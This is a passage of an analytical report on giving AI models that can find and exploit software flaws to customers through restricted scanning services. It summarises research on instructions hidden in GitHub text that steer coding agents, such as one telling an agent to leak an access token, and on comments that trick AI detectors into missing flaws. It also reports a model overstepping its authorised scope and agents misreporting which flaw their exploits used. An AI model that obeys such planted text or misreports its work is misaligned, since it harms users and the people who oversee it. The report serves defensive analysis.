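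ExploitBench gives some reason to think the model matters more than the harness for difficult exploits. OpenAI's coding tool raised GPT-5.5 from no exploits to one, while Mythos Preview reached 18 with the plain test software. The tool did cut the average cost of a GPT-5.5 run from $51 to $10. A good harness may help a lot with searching for flaws but much less with the long chain of reasoning that a browser exploit requires.

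Riegler and colleagues accept that restriction gives defenders time, though they think it does so mainly for particular exploits against particular products. They also accept that building an effective harness takes expertise, and that their own result without the harness's hand-made parts suggests a typical attacker would have nothing without a strong model. They reply that governments worry mostly about states and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that a harness becomes easy to use once someone publishes it. They agree that results from one planted target don't generalise. They still consider restrictions on models necessary because attackers won't follow rules about testing their own systems.

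The strongest argument for restriction, which appears in their own paper, is that a developer's test shows only what that developer got out of a model, and someone with a better harness may get more. It is reasonable to withhold a model whose limits nobody knows. Similarly, a developer who gives a finding to a weak model and gets no exploit has shown only that this combination of model and finding failed.

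If Riegler and colleagues are right about finding flaws, a determined attacker could find the same flaws with an open-weight model and a good harness. That would weaken the assumption that attackers lack an equal model.

### Between a working exploit and an attack

Xiao and colleagues note that an attacker whose exploit works in a test still has to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Their Firefox tests ran the JavaScript engine outside the browser. In the browser, an engine exploit gives the attacker something like control of one tab, and reaching the rest of the computer usually requires another flaw. To use their Windows exploits, an attacker must already have an ordinary account on the machine.

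Lee and Brumley also warn against treating ExploitBench scores as rates of real attacks. A real attacker needs a program that does something useful after taking control, gets past security software and survives a restart. The exploit must also work when the attacker doesn't know the exact version the victim is running. In the benchmark, the model has a copy of the exact target and can test against it as often as its turns allow.

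None of these tests measures whom attackers would target or how much harm they would do. An exploit for a program on a billion phones may cause little damage if everyone updates within a day, while one for an obscure hospital system could be disastrous. Records of real exploitation are better evidence of both.

The tests may also underestimate what attackers can do. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits, with no clear sign of levelling off. Some of the flaws are probably impossible to exploit, so the model's success rate on the exploitable ones is probably higher than the reported 17%. A human expert could also finish a partial exploit that the benchmark counts as a failure.

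For a bounded output channel, the most important omission is a comparison between attackers with and without a finding. The headline results compare models given the same information, so they show that Mythos Preview can do more with a patch than Opus 4.8 can, but not how much the patch improved either model's chances. To measure a finding's effect, researchers would need to give one group of weak models the code alone and another group the same code with a finding from Mythos, exactly as Claude Security delivers it. The difference in successful exploits would be the misuse uplift that Brown and colleagues define. Removing the reproduction steps or the explanation of the attack from some findings would show which parts help attackers most.

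### Reducing the value of leaked knowledge

Defenders can respond by shortening the patch gap. Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of roughly monthly. This should reduce the number of days an exploit is useful, but it doesn't stop a model that can write one in an hour. In the earlier inequality, F (the time until the target installs the fix) would have to fall from weeks to hours. Publishers of open-source software could get closer to that by keeping a fix private until the update is ready to install. Users would still have to install it, and Xiao and colleagues expect this to be particularly hard for medical devices and industrial control systems, which often allow updates only during fixed maintenance periods.

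A more lasting solution is to have fewer exploitable flaws. Memory-safe programming languages such as Rust prevent most mistakes like the photo viewer's overflow, because the language checks that data fits in the space set aside for it. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical components to such languages and adding defences that block whole classes of exploit. In ExploitGym, existing defences stopped more than two-thirds of Mythos Preview's successful exploits. But rewriting old software takes years, and some flaws would remain. For example, several of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench come from a compiler that produces the wrong instructions, which a safer language would not necessarily prevent.

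Developers can also send findings only to people who can fix the software, as they do when they scan a project themselves and report privately to its maintainers. A scanning service can do this by strictly checking that its users own the software they submit. These restrictions help protect against the exploitation of flaws that maintainers haven't heard of, which faster patching can't do because there is no patch to install.

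The ability to write exploits can also help with repairs. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's study, yet Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and gained full control with one rated "unlikely". An organisation that relied on those ratings might have delayed that patch. Lee and Brumley suggest using a model's progress towards an exploit to decide which flaws to fix first. A system with a bounded output channel could run that test internally and give the customer only the resulting priority. An attacker who saw the priority could still learn which flaws were worth the effort, but would learn much less than from the exploit itself.

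## Experiments and rules on the input side

Whether a finding helps defence or attack depends largely on whose software it describes. The makers of the photo viewer can use a report on the caption overflow to start a repair, while a stranger who submitted the same code can use it for reconnaissance, the stage at which an attacker looks for a way in. Both users receive the same report, so a limit on outputs does not separate them.

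Even without a prompt box, a customer can also misuse a channel by submitting material that contains text to steer the model, or by collecting enough findings to train another model on them.

### Whose code a customer may scan

Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security promise to scan only code that they or their company own and have all the necessary rights to scan. Anthropic rules out third-party code, including open-source projects "other than those included in your company's codebase(s)". The exception is sensible, because a scan that had to skip every open-source library would miss many of the flaws in a commercial product. But on a natural reading, it also lets a customer scan almost any library by adding it to a company project.

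The technical checks cover much less than the promise. On GitHub, an owner of the customer's organisation has to install Anthropic's app and choose which repositories it can read. Claude Security then checks that each user's own GitHub account belongs to that organisation. These checks stop an outsider from scanning a company's private code without help from inside, but they don't establish who owns the code. Anyone can copy a public project into their own GitHub organisation, install the app there and pass both checks.

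In mid-October, Claude Security accepted only repositories on GitHub's website or on a company's own GitHub server, according to Anthropic. By the end of the month it also accepted other servers, including publicly accessible ones that customers run themselves. For these, the customer supplies the repository's address and an access token, which works like a password. The token shows that its holder can read the repository, but it doesn't prove that the holder owns the code, because a customer could copy someone else's project onto their own server.

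OpenAI says Daybreak users may work on systems that they own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test. This rule suits security companies and hired testers, who rarely own the systems they test. But authorisation is usually a private agreement, so it is even harder for OpenAI to verify than ownership. The company reviews each applicant before granting access and, for GPT-6 Cyber, checks that requests come from approved network addresses, but these checks identify only the user and not the system being targeted.

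Codex Security, the successor to Aardvark, comes in several versions. OpenAI's *Codex Security* covers the cloud version, which scans connected GitHub repositories and returns findings and proposed patches. This version includes Daybreak Blue's looser safeguards, but only inside the product, much as Claude Security limits Mythos to scans. The page explains how administrators assign permissions to their staff but doesn't mention any check on who owns a repository.

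OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* tells users of the command-line version to start with a repository they own "or have permission to assess". The tool can scan many repositories in one run from a list of addresses. *How to scan your code with the Codex Security CLI*, a developer's guide, notes that the tool's menu of repositories leaves out forks, which are copies of other people's projects. Users can supply a list of addresses instead, so the omission is a convenience that offers little protection.

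| Service | What the software checks | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Security, code on GitHub | An owner installed the app, and the user belongs to the organisation | The customer owns the code and has the rights to scan it |
| Claude Security, other servers | The address and token work | Same |
| Codex Security | The user has access to the product; the cloud version also needs a connected GitHub repository | Command-line users own the code or have permission to assess it |
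| Daybreak, direct access | OpenAI approved the user; GPT-6 Cyber also needs an approved network address | The user owns or operates the system, or has explicit authorisation to test it |

In a managed service, a person can check that the customer owns the target. OpenAI expects its partners to agree on the boundaries of each engagement with the customer. A consultant who has signed a contract with a hospital and spoken to its IT staff will probably notice if the target belongs to a different hospital. This is the best ownership check in any of the designs, but it is too slow and expensive for a service that scans every change to a company's code.

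According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the model itself to stay within the scope that researchers set. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* adds that OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. In OpenAI's own tests without the usual safety instructions, the model overstepped its limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. These figures measure whether the model stays within the stated scope. A model that always does so will still attack a network if the user lies about being authorised to test it.

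### What stronger proof would cost

A scanning service could ask for better evidence, such as by generating a random string and asking the customer to add it to the project's official repository, which only someone who controls the repository can do. It could also compare submitted code with public projects and either withhold findings on any code that matches or send them to the project's maintainers first.

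In the invented example above, a stricter ownership check removed most of the exploits that remained after steering had become rare, so such measures might help a lot. But they would also burden honest customers. A company that uses an open-source library usually can't write to the library's official repository. If the service withholds findings about that library, the company keeps running code with a flaw that Mythos has already found. Sending the finding to the maintainers first protects everyone else who uses the library, but the customer who paid for the scan has to wait.

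Matching would also be unreliable. An attacker could rename functions and rearrange files until the copy no longer resembled the original. A looser comparison would catch some of these disguised copies, but would also flag more companies whose own code happens to resemble a public project.

Independent researchers would lose the most, because much of their work is examining other people's software to report flaws. They can apply for vetted access instead. For open-source projects, letting maintainers request scans is better than trying to verify every customer, because the findings go to the people who can fix the original code.

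### Instructions hidden in the material

A language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it has to examine as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in the material for the model to follow. Source code has many places to put them, such as comments, test files and documentation. Codex Security can also examine tickets, security advisories and bug bounty reports, according to OpenAI, and strangers write many of these.

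A customer might try to manipulate a scanner to get more than a finding out of the restricted model. An outsider who contributes to a project might try to manipulate the project's scanner to hide a flaw or to misuse whatever access the scanner has. Researchers have mostly studied attacks by outsiders.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports how often outsiders attempt prompt injection against coding agents on GitHub. The researchers searched 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display but an AI agent receives. Language models sorted the results, and the researchers reviewed every remaining item by hand. They found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI agents. Only 43 of these were attacks, about one for every 3.3 million items searched.

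The attacks were rare but carefully made. More than half targeted the agents that a project's maintainers use to sort issues, review changes or run automated tests. About one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had read the project's setup first. In one case, a normal-looking bug report contained a hidden instruction for the agent to copy an access token to a place where a later step could leak it.

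Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five models outside GitHub. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. When the researchers removed the hidden comments before the model read the text, no attack worked. That is an encouraging result for a simple defence, but the defence only covers text that people can't see. An attacker can also put visible instructions in a source file that nobody reads closely.

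Success rates are higher when researchers design the attacks. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents on repositories with poisoned files. In one task, the agent had to set up a programming environment, and the harmful instruction was in a configuration file. The researchers also varied how the user worded the request. The table below shows how often the attack succeeded in this task.

| Agent and model | Baseline request | Terse request | Vague request with typos |
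|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 17.5% | 37.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 14.3% |

The percentages are consistent with about 40 runs each, so differences of a few points mean little. But with the baseline request, GPT-5.4 followed the planted instruction nearly twice as often in Codex as in OpenCode, which suggests that the software around the model matters a good deal. On another task, GPT-5.4's rate in Codex reached 51.3%.

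Wording effects slightly favour bounded channels. Users of a coding agent choose their own wording, which can make an attack more likely to work. In a bounded channel, the developer writes the request once and can test many versions before choosing one.

Newer models resist prompt injection better, though attacks through outside material remain harder to stop. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly in the chat and higher rates for those that came through tools and external content. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Persistent attackers can still succeed against many models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition whose organisers kept 2,679 successful attacks as a benchmark. The benchmark covers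 41 kinds of harmful behaviour, with up to nine attacks for each pairing of a model with a behaviour. The average was seven, though some pairings had no successful attacks.

### Talking a scanner out of a finding

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a scanning service. The experiment tested whether comments in source code could make AI vulnerability detectors miss a flaw they would otherwise report. Comments don't affect how a program runs. In the photo viewer, a comment might describe an earlier check that rejects long captions, when no such check exists.

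In their set-up, an attacking model writes a working function that passes the project's tests but contains a real flaw. The function uses a memory address that may be empty, which typically crashes the program. If the detector reports the flaw, the attacking model reads the detector's explanation, identifies the assumption behind the verdict, and writes a comment that contradicts it. It tries ten styles of comment, from a short note to an invented report from a testing tool. If none works, it revises them for up to five rounds.

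In tests on 125 flaws based on real ones, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of four detectors, and every time against one. Comments that guided the detector's reasoning or contained made-up results from other tools worked best.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a current commercial scanner. Two of the detectors used small open-weight models, and the others used GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, all far weaker than Mythos. The attacker could also query a local copy of the detector without rate limits or abuse detection. But the attack depended on a detector giving too much weight to claims it could not check, and a stronger model could make the same mistake.

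The attack worked in large part because of the detector's explanation. A Claude Security finding has a section headed "Why Claude believes it", which would be similarly useful to a dishonest employee with access to the project, though an outside contributor would not normally see it. Removing the section would make such attacks harder, but it would also give honest developers less evidence for deciding whether a finding is a false alarm.

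### What a fixed output format stops

A developer can enforce an output format with a schema, which lists the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. In a Claude Security finding, the severity must be one of four levels and the location must be a file and a range of lines. If the system rejects any output that doesn't fit the schema, a customer who steers the model can't receive a separate exploit file or continue the conversation.

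Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attack gets past any schema, because "no flaw found" is a valid result, as is a severity of "low" for a critical flaw. These failures reduce the benefit to defenders, who may trust a clean scan and stop looking, but they don't give anyone the restricted model's offensive skill.

A schema also does little to restrict free text. If each written section of a finding could hold 2,000 characters, it could fit a short program or precise instructions for building one. Until October, findings had a field for step-by-step reproduction. The current format doesn't list that field, but the section on how the attack works could hold the same information.

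A scanner can also do damage before it produces any output. Some scanners run the code they examine to confirm a flaw. The command-line version of Codex Security runs with the permissions of the person who starts it and doesn't pause for approval, so OpenAI advises users to remove unrelated credentials first. If an injected instruction made the agent send a password to an outsider during the scan, the finding could still look normal.

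A customer who wants to steer the model is in a stronger position than most of the attackers in these experiments, because the customer controls all the code, can add documents and edit the threat model, and reads the result. Anthropic says that two scans of the same code can return different results, so a failed attempt may work on a second try. But the model's reasoning stays hidden, which should greatly increase the number of attempts needed if Kaneko and Baldwin's results apply here. The channel most needs a test in which skilled people with ordinary Claude Security accounts try to get an exploit out of it.

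### Separating instructions from evidence

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore instructions and unproven claims in the material. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that this gave limited protection, even when the detector also had to judge the code before it considered the comments. Two other defences worked substantially better. In one, a separate run of the detector analysed the code with all comments removed, and the main run started from that analysis. In the other, a different model deleted any comment it could not verify from the code.

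Both defences require extra model calls. Deleting comments can also remove true ones, such as a note that only administrators can reach a function. Wu and Nita-Rotaru rejected deleting every comment because earlier research showed that comments help models find flaws. The same problem applies to the documents that Claude Security accepts from customers, because they explain what the code doesn't show.

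Isolation is already common in other products. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads fetched web pages in a separate context window, which keeps their text away from the main session. A scanner could similarly let one model read the customer's documents and pass only a few fixed facts to Mythos, such as whether the program is reachable from the internet. This would bound the channel at both ends, but customers could no longer explain anything unusual about their system, so they would probably get more false alarms.

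Filtering by keywords would be a poor substitute. When Nakibly and Babo tried it on a month of GitHub activity, 116 of the 123 candidates were false positives. Many were ordinary English, and 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks, which a security scanner's customers write all the time. Blocking all hidden text for AI agents would be no better, since Nakibly and Babo found about 52 other uses of it for every attack. Two-thirds of the hidden texts were notes that projects had left to coordinate their own agents.

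A developer can also limit what the model can do if an injection succeeds. A principal engineer writing for TechRadar argues that fixed rules outside the model, never the model itself, should determine what it may access or change, and recommends storing logs where the model can't alter them. For a scanner, this could mean running the code in a sandbox with no internet access and no passwords. The scanner would then confirm fewer flaws, because some appear only when a program communicates with other services.

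Finally, another model could read each finding before delivery and remove working exploit code. This would catch some successful steering, whatever method the customer used. But it is also the defence most likely to remove something a legitimate user needs, since a developer may want the exact input that triggers a flaw in order to test a repair.

Training the scanning model to refuse offensive work would probably be self-defeating. Axios reported that many defenders already face high refusal rates from the leading models, and a scanner that refused as often would struggle to determine which flaws an attacker could exploit.

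### Copying the model through its findings

To distil a scanner, a copier would train a second model, called the student, to produce the same findings as Mythos when given the same code. If the student learned the general pattern, it could look for flaws in code that Mythos had never read, and the channel's limits would not apply to the student.

The student might also be more willing to help attackers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on preventing distillation, notes that distilled models often lose the safety training of the model they copy. It also mentions recent US legislative proposals against extracting capabilities from closed models.

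A channel withholds the model's reasoning, which is the most valuable training material. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) argues that training on outputs alone works, but that adding the reasoning works substantially better. A student model that is given the reasoning can learn from each step instead of having to discover how to reach the answer. Hiding the reasoning is not a complete defence, though. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) examines whether a model remains protected if users see only final answers or short summaries, and presents its work as a reason to develop stronger defences.

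A Claude Security finding falls between a bare answer and a full record of reasoning. It gives the faulty lines, evidence from other files and the reason the flaw is exploitable. From the photo viewer finding, a student could learn to connect an unchecked length with an overflow. The finding doesn't include the hours Mythos spent choosing which files to open and discarding wrong ideas. A student would therefore probably learn to recognise a flaw in a short piece of code more easily than to search a large program for one.

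Patches are likely to be worse training material. A patch shows what changed but often not why, and researchers already have large public collections of security fixes. Wu and Nita-Rotaru took their coding tasks from one of these collections. A patch from Mythos would add something new mainly when it fixed a kind of flaw missing from them.

This assessment rests on experiments in other fields. The chemistry study by Kaunismaa and colleagues, which mostly used about 5,000 outputs, gives a rough idea of scale. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) evaluated its student models on mathematics and programming problems. It did not train them on the outputs of closed commercial models, because the major providers' terms restrict this. These terms discourage honest researchers from measuring the risk but do much less to stop a determined copier. A fair test would train one student model on public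 security fixes and another on the same fixes plus several thousand Mythos findings, then compare them on new code.

### Making copying harder

Researchers have developed ways to alter a model's visible reasoning so that it stays readable but is bad training material for other models. *Hiding in Plain Sight* reports that student models trained on such altered reasoning performed worse, and that its method kept the text coherent, whereas competing methods left visible traces. This approach is a poor fit for a scanner because an explanation of a flaw altered enough to mislead a student model could also mislead the programmer who has to repair the flaw.

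Rate limits are more practical. Project Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or roughly 200 each. A customer who wanted 5,000 findings to train a copy of the model would need about 25 times that average, which should stand out. The comparison is rough, because the customer could also use minor findings and scan the same code repeatedly to get differently worded explanations. The customer could also spread the work over several companies' accounts.

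A strict limit would mainly hurt large organisations. A bank with thousands of repositories might reach 5,000 findings through legitimate use in its first month, and would then have to leave the rest of its code unscanned. A developer could instead review accounts that pass the limit and check whether the customer is fixing what the scans find. Claude Security already tracks fixes, so an account with thousands of findings and almost no fixes would be easy to spot, though it could belong to either a copier or a company with too few programmers.

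Monitoring of this kind requires the developer to keep data about customers' code and its unrepaired flaws. Anthropic does not offer Claude Security to customers who require it to keep none of their data. It directs them instead to the plugin, which never runs on Mythos. Some of the organisations with the most sensitive software therefore can't use the strongest scanner.

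## Field data on released findings and patches

Mythos Preview turned some patches into exploits in the laboratory. Since April 2026, companies with restricted models have published enough advisories and patches for researchers to start checking whether real attackers do the same.

These records cover companies that had direct access to a restricted model and developers that scanned other people's software themselves. There seem to be no comparable figures for Claude Security customers.

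### Disclosures by the Glasswing firms

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares companies that had Mythos Preview with companies that could not get it. Most publicly disclosed flaws are listed in the CVE catalogue, a shared international record that gives the date and affected vendor for each entry. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, collected all 176,384 CVE entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database.

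The group with access has 13 large US organisations. Twelve are the launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, and the other is IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic's terms bar companies under Chinese control from all its models. Mosk also added nine Russian firms, but they had only ten disclosed flaws between them in the period, so they did not change the result.

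The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. Suppose the Glasswing firms' disclosures tripled while the Chinese firms' rose by half. Mosk would assume that the Glasswing firms' disclosures would also have risen by half without the model, and would attribute the remaining doubling to access. This only works if disclosures in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. That can't be observed directly, but the groups' trends did not differ significantly in the months before access, and a test using a false launch date one year earlier found no effect.

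In the six months from April, disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to those by the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm per month on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their previous level, so the increase was not just in trivial bugs.

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the comparison group. Five companies (Tenda, TOTOLINK, Huawei, TP-Link and Foxit) account for about two-thirds of the Chinese flaws, and several mainly make routers. When Mosk used 26 large companies outside China instead, the increase was only about 40%, with weaker statistical support. That figure is probably too low. The comparison had to stop in May, before Anthropic gave the model to about 150 more organisations, and the Glasswing firms' disclosures kept rising after that. Some of the 26 may also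 have had the model from the start, since Anthropic shared it with more than 40 unnamed organisations at launch.

The 120% figure could be too high. Anthropic chose firms with large security teams, which might have expanded their searches anyway. Disclosure rules also differ in China, where firms must report flaws to a ministry within two days and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. Mosk found no sign that China tightened these rules around the launch, so the rules probably explain why Chinese firms disclose less, but not why the gap widened.

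A bigger difficulty is that the firms' own teams account for only about a third of the increase in flaws found, even though their credited finds rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32. Reports from outsiders, who did not have Mythos Preview, roughly tripled, mostly because of people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of these newcomers may have been using public AI models to look for flaws at the best-known companies. The eightfold rise in internal finds is much better evidence that access to the restricted model made a difference.

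Mosk also found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' reports to vendors, records when it reported each flaw and when the vendor had a fix. The Glasswing firms did not slow down relative to other vendors, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package software for users, still shipped fixes for the firms' flaws in a median of one day. These figures leave out flaws that nobody has yet fixed and disclosed, and they don't show when users installed the fixes.

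Outside researchers seem to have moved to other vendors' software. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who were credited with reporting at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the software of other vendors outside China. They were no less likely to be active. If this is right, companies without Mythos Preview benefited somewhat from it. But the numbers are small, about one fewer Glasswing flaw per researcher every two years, and part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

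### Whether attackers used the extra disclosures

Mosk dated real attacks using two catalogues of exploited flaws, one from the US government's cybersecurity agency and one from the security firm VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms' share.

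A rise in disclosures can explain this drop without any fall in attacks. The 13 firms used to disclose about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited roughly 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.7%. Disclosures then rose by roughly two-thirds, and the share fell to roughly 1.0%, about what it would be if attackers still exploited 6.5. Mosk found no significant change in the number of exploited flaws and describes the lower share as dilution.

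Hundreds of additional advisories apparently didn't lead to additional attacks, but this result is tentative. Mosk compared the number of exploited flaws with that of the 26 companies outside China, and the comparison covers only two months of disclosures after the launch, April and May. The data rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms' products but not a moderate increase. The catalogues also record when an attack became publicly known, which can be long after it began.

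The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds, in line with disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws from a longer list. That is reassuring only while their capacity stays limited, since an attacker whose model writes exploits automatically has less need to choose.

If defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, the number of zero-day attacks should eventually fall. It has not fallen so far, although attackers probably developed most of this year's zero-day exploits before the launch.

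None of this tests a bounded output channel. The Glasswing firms could prompt Mythos Preview directly, they used it largely on their own products, and they decided when to publish. Outsiders usually learned of a flaw only once a fix was available. A Claude Security customer receives the finding before any fix exists, and may have submitted someone else's code. Mosk's study therefore helps answer whether published advisories and patches contribute to attacks, but it can't show how often customers would steer a scan or misuse a finding the maintainer has never seen.

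### How soon attackers exploit a disclosed flaw

Mosk's data also give a baseline for the patch gap. The table covers flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, before Project Glasswing began, with follow-up to late October 2026.

| | Glasswing firms | 26 large firms outside China | Chinese firms | All other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 9,246 | 5,287 | 3,906 | 84,790 |
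| Share that attackers exploited | 2.4% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Of those, share with attacks before publication | 57% | 44% | 25% | 41% |
| Median days from publication to first evidence of attack | 0 | 6 | 175 | 17 |

Attackers who exploit a Glasswing firm's flaw have usually started before the flaw is made public. About 19% of the exploited flaws had their first known attack in the 90 days after publication, which is about 42 of all 9,246 flaws, or 0.5%. By contrast, 4.6% of all the flaws had public exploit code by October 2026. In the invented example in the section on the risk argument, attackers turn 5% of public patches into exploits before users update. That rate may be about right for writing exploits but seems roughly ten times too high for using them, at least before models like Mythos Preview existed.

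The 175-day figure for Chinese firms probably reflects slow detection, because many of the attacks are on home routers and cameras, which few organisations monitor closely. This weakens Mosk's comparison over short periods, because attackers may have exploited Chinese products just as quickly without anyone noticing.

Google's figures are less encouraging. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, which relays a report by The Hacker News, Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that the group also warned of a similar trend in the number of exploited flaws. If both doubled, the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited did not fall.

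The two results may be compatible. Google appears to have counted flaws in all software over a longer period, while Mosk's count of attacks covers 13 firms with unusually good security teams. Attackers could be leaving those firms' new flaws alone and exploiting more flaws in products whose makers respond slowly. Or Mosk's short window may have missed the increase. The data can't yet show whether attackers have become faster since the launch, because only five of the Glasswing flaws in Mosk's launch window had their first known attack within 90 days after disclosure.

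### Anthropic's reports to open-source projects

For its own scans of open-source software, Anthropic (2026) gives the following totals for 2 November on its disclosure dashboard:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 3,225 |
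| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Reviewers from six security firms try to reproduce each candidate and judge its severity. They confirmed 94.2% of those they examined, which is a good result for an automated scanner. But Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity candidates, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590. The definition of valid is also generous, because it includes flaws that someone had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the code is not normally reachable.

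Anthropic describes the 5,087 reports as vulnerabilities, but 3,225 of them went to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Sometimes the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Sending reports unchecked gets them out sooner but shifts the checking from Anthropic's contractors to the projects, many of which have few staff.

Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic counts only the patches it knows of and patches lag behind reports. When Project Glasswing launched in April, Anthropic wrote that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. About 98% of all candidates still have no patch, though some of them are false alarms or duplicates.

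Once the disclosure period for a flaw ends, the dashboard publishes a short title, and even that can reveal a lot. One title for the web server nginx names the faulty function, the file and line number, and the kind of request header and configuration that trigger the overflow. A skilled attacker might need little more to start on a proof of concept, and a Claude Security finding contains far more information than the title.

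### OpenAI's Linux and Firefox results

In mid-October, OpenAI used the model it later released as GPT-6 Cyber to scan the Linux kernel, which runs on Android phones and much of the world's cloud infrastructure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the run in detail.

One group of agents picked out the parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group searched those parts and found 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each one on an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724. Agents that specialised in exploits used the most promising flaws to write 1,169 programs that gave an ordinary user full control of a standard Linux system. Many of these programs used the same flaw in different ways, so OpenAI grouped them by the patch that would stop them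 and counted 948 distinct flaws. The agents wrote a patch for each, and human researchers reviewed the exploits and patches before sending anything to the maintainers.

The automated part took about 30 hours and cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or about $1,280 per exploitable flaw. This excludes the time people spent building the system and checking its work. According to ENTER.CO, a July run with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, so the cost per exploit fell by more than half in three months. All these exploits require an account on the machine, so none would by itself let an attacker in from the internet.

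In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but OpenAI's own checks found that 20 of them had used a different zero-day from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit used the assigned flaw.

Press accounts differ slightly on how many flaws the run reproduced. ITPro gives 1,726, but several others give 1,724, which matches the 74.7% success rate that OpenAI reported. By the end of the analysis, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws, were preparing patches for 43 and were publicly discussing 299. The accounts also differ on whether the 61 fixes followed OpenAI's reports. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux* reads as though they did. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) attributes the fixes to the maintainers' own work, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber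 model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* uses them to show that some of the flaws were not new. Infobae's version is more likely, although it places this activity within the 30-hour run, while Help Net Security and ENTER.CO both give ten days, which includes the manual review.

The 948 patches that OpenAI's agents wrote are proposals. The number that maintainers eventually accept would be a better measure of what the run achieved than the 61 fixes. OpenAI says it has sent hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious flaws at the Linux community's request, and is sending the rest in stages.

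For outsiders, the Linux run worked like a very strict output channel. The model wrote more than a thousand exploits, OpenAI's staff used them to judge which flaws mattered most, and the maintainers were meant to receive reports and patches. OpenAI also withheld the details of ten apparently new exploitation techniques from its public account. The run shows that a developer can use a model's offensive ability to rank repairs without giving that ability to the people who make the repairs. But no outsider chose the target or supplied any text, so the run provides little evidence about a service with customers.

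Mondo's *OpenAI stvorio AI čudovište* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox and showed that 30 known flaws were worse than reported. ITPro implies that Mozilla has patched all 81. Hardwareluxx puts the figure at more than 60, which fits better with other reports that Mozilla has fixed "many" of them.

Mozilla can repair flaws much more easily than most open-source projects because it has paid staff and controls its own releases. An earlier Firefox fix is a rare example of defenders acting first. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mozilla patched a flaw found with GPT-5.5 two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays for new exploits. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. The report doesn't establish why, but one explanation is that several of them were relying on the same flaw.

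### Why the repair backlog matters

Before a scan, a flaw may sit unnoticed in the code for years. Afterwards, the developer, the reviewers and the maintainer have a written description of it on their computers, and sometimes a working exploit. An attacker who broke into any of those computers could learn about the flaw without having to search for it. Each finding therefore remains a risk until users have installed a fix.

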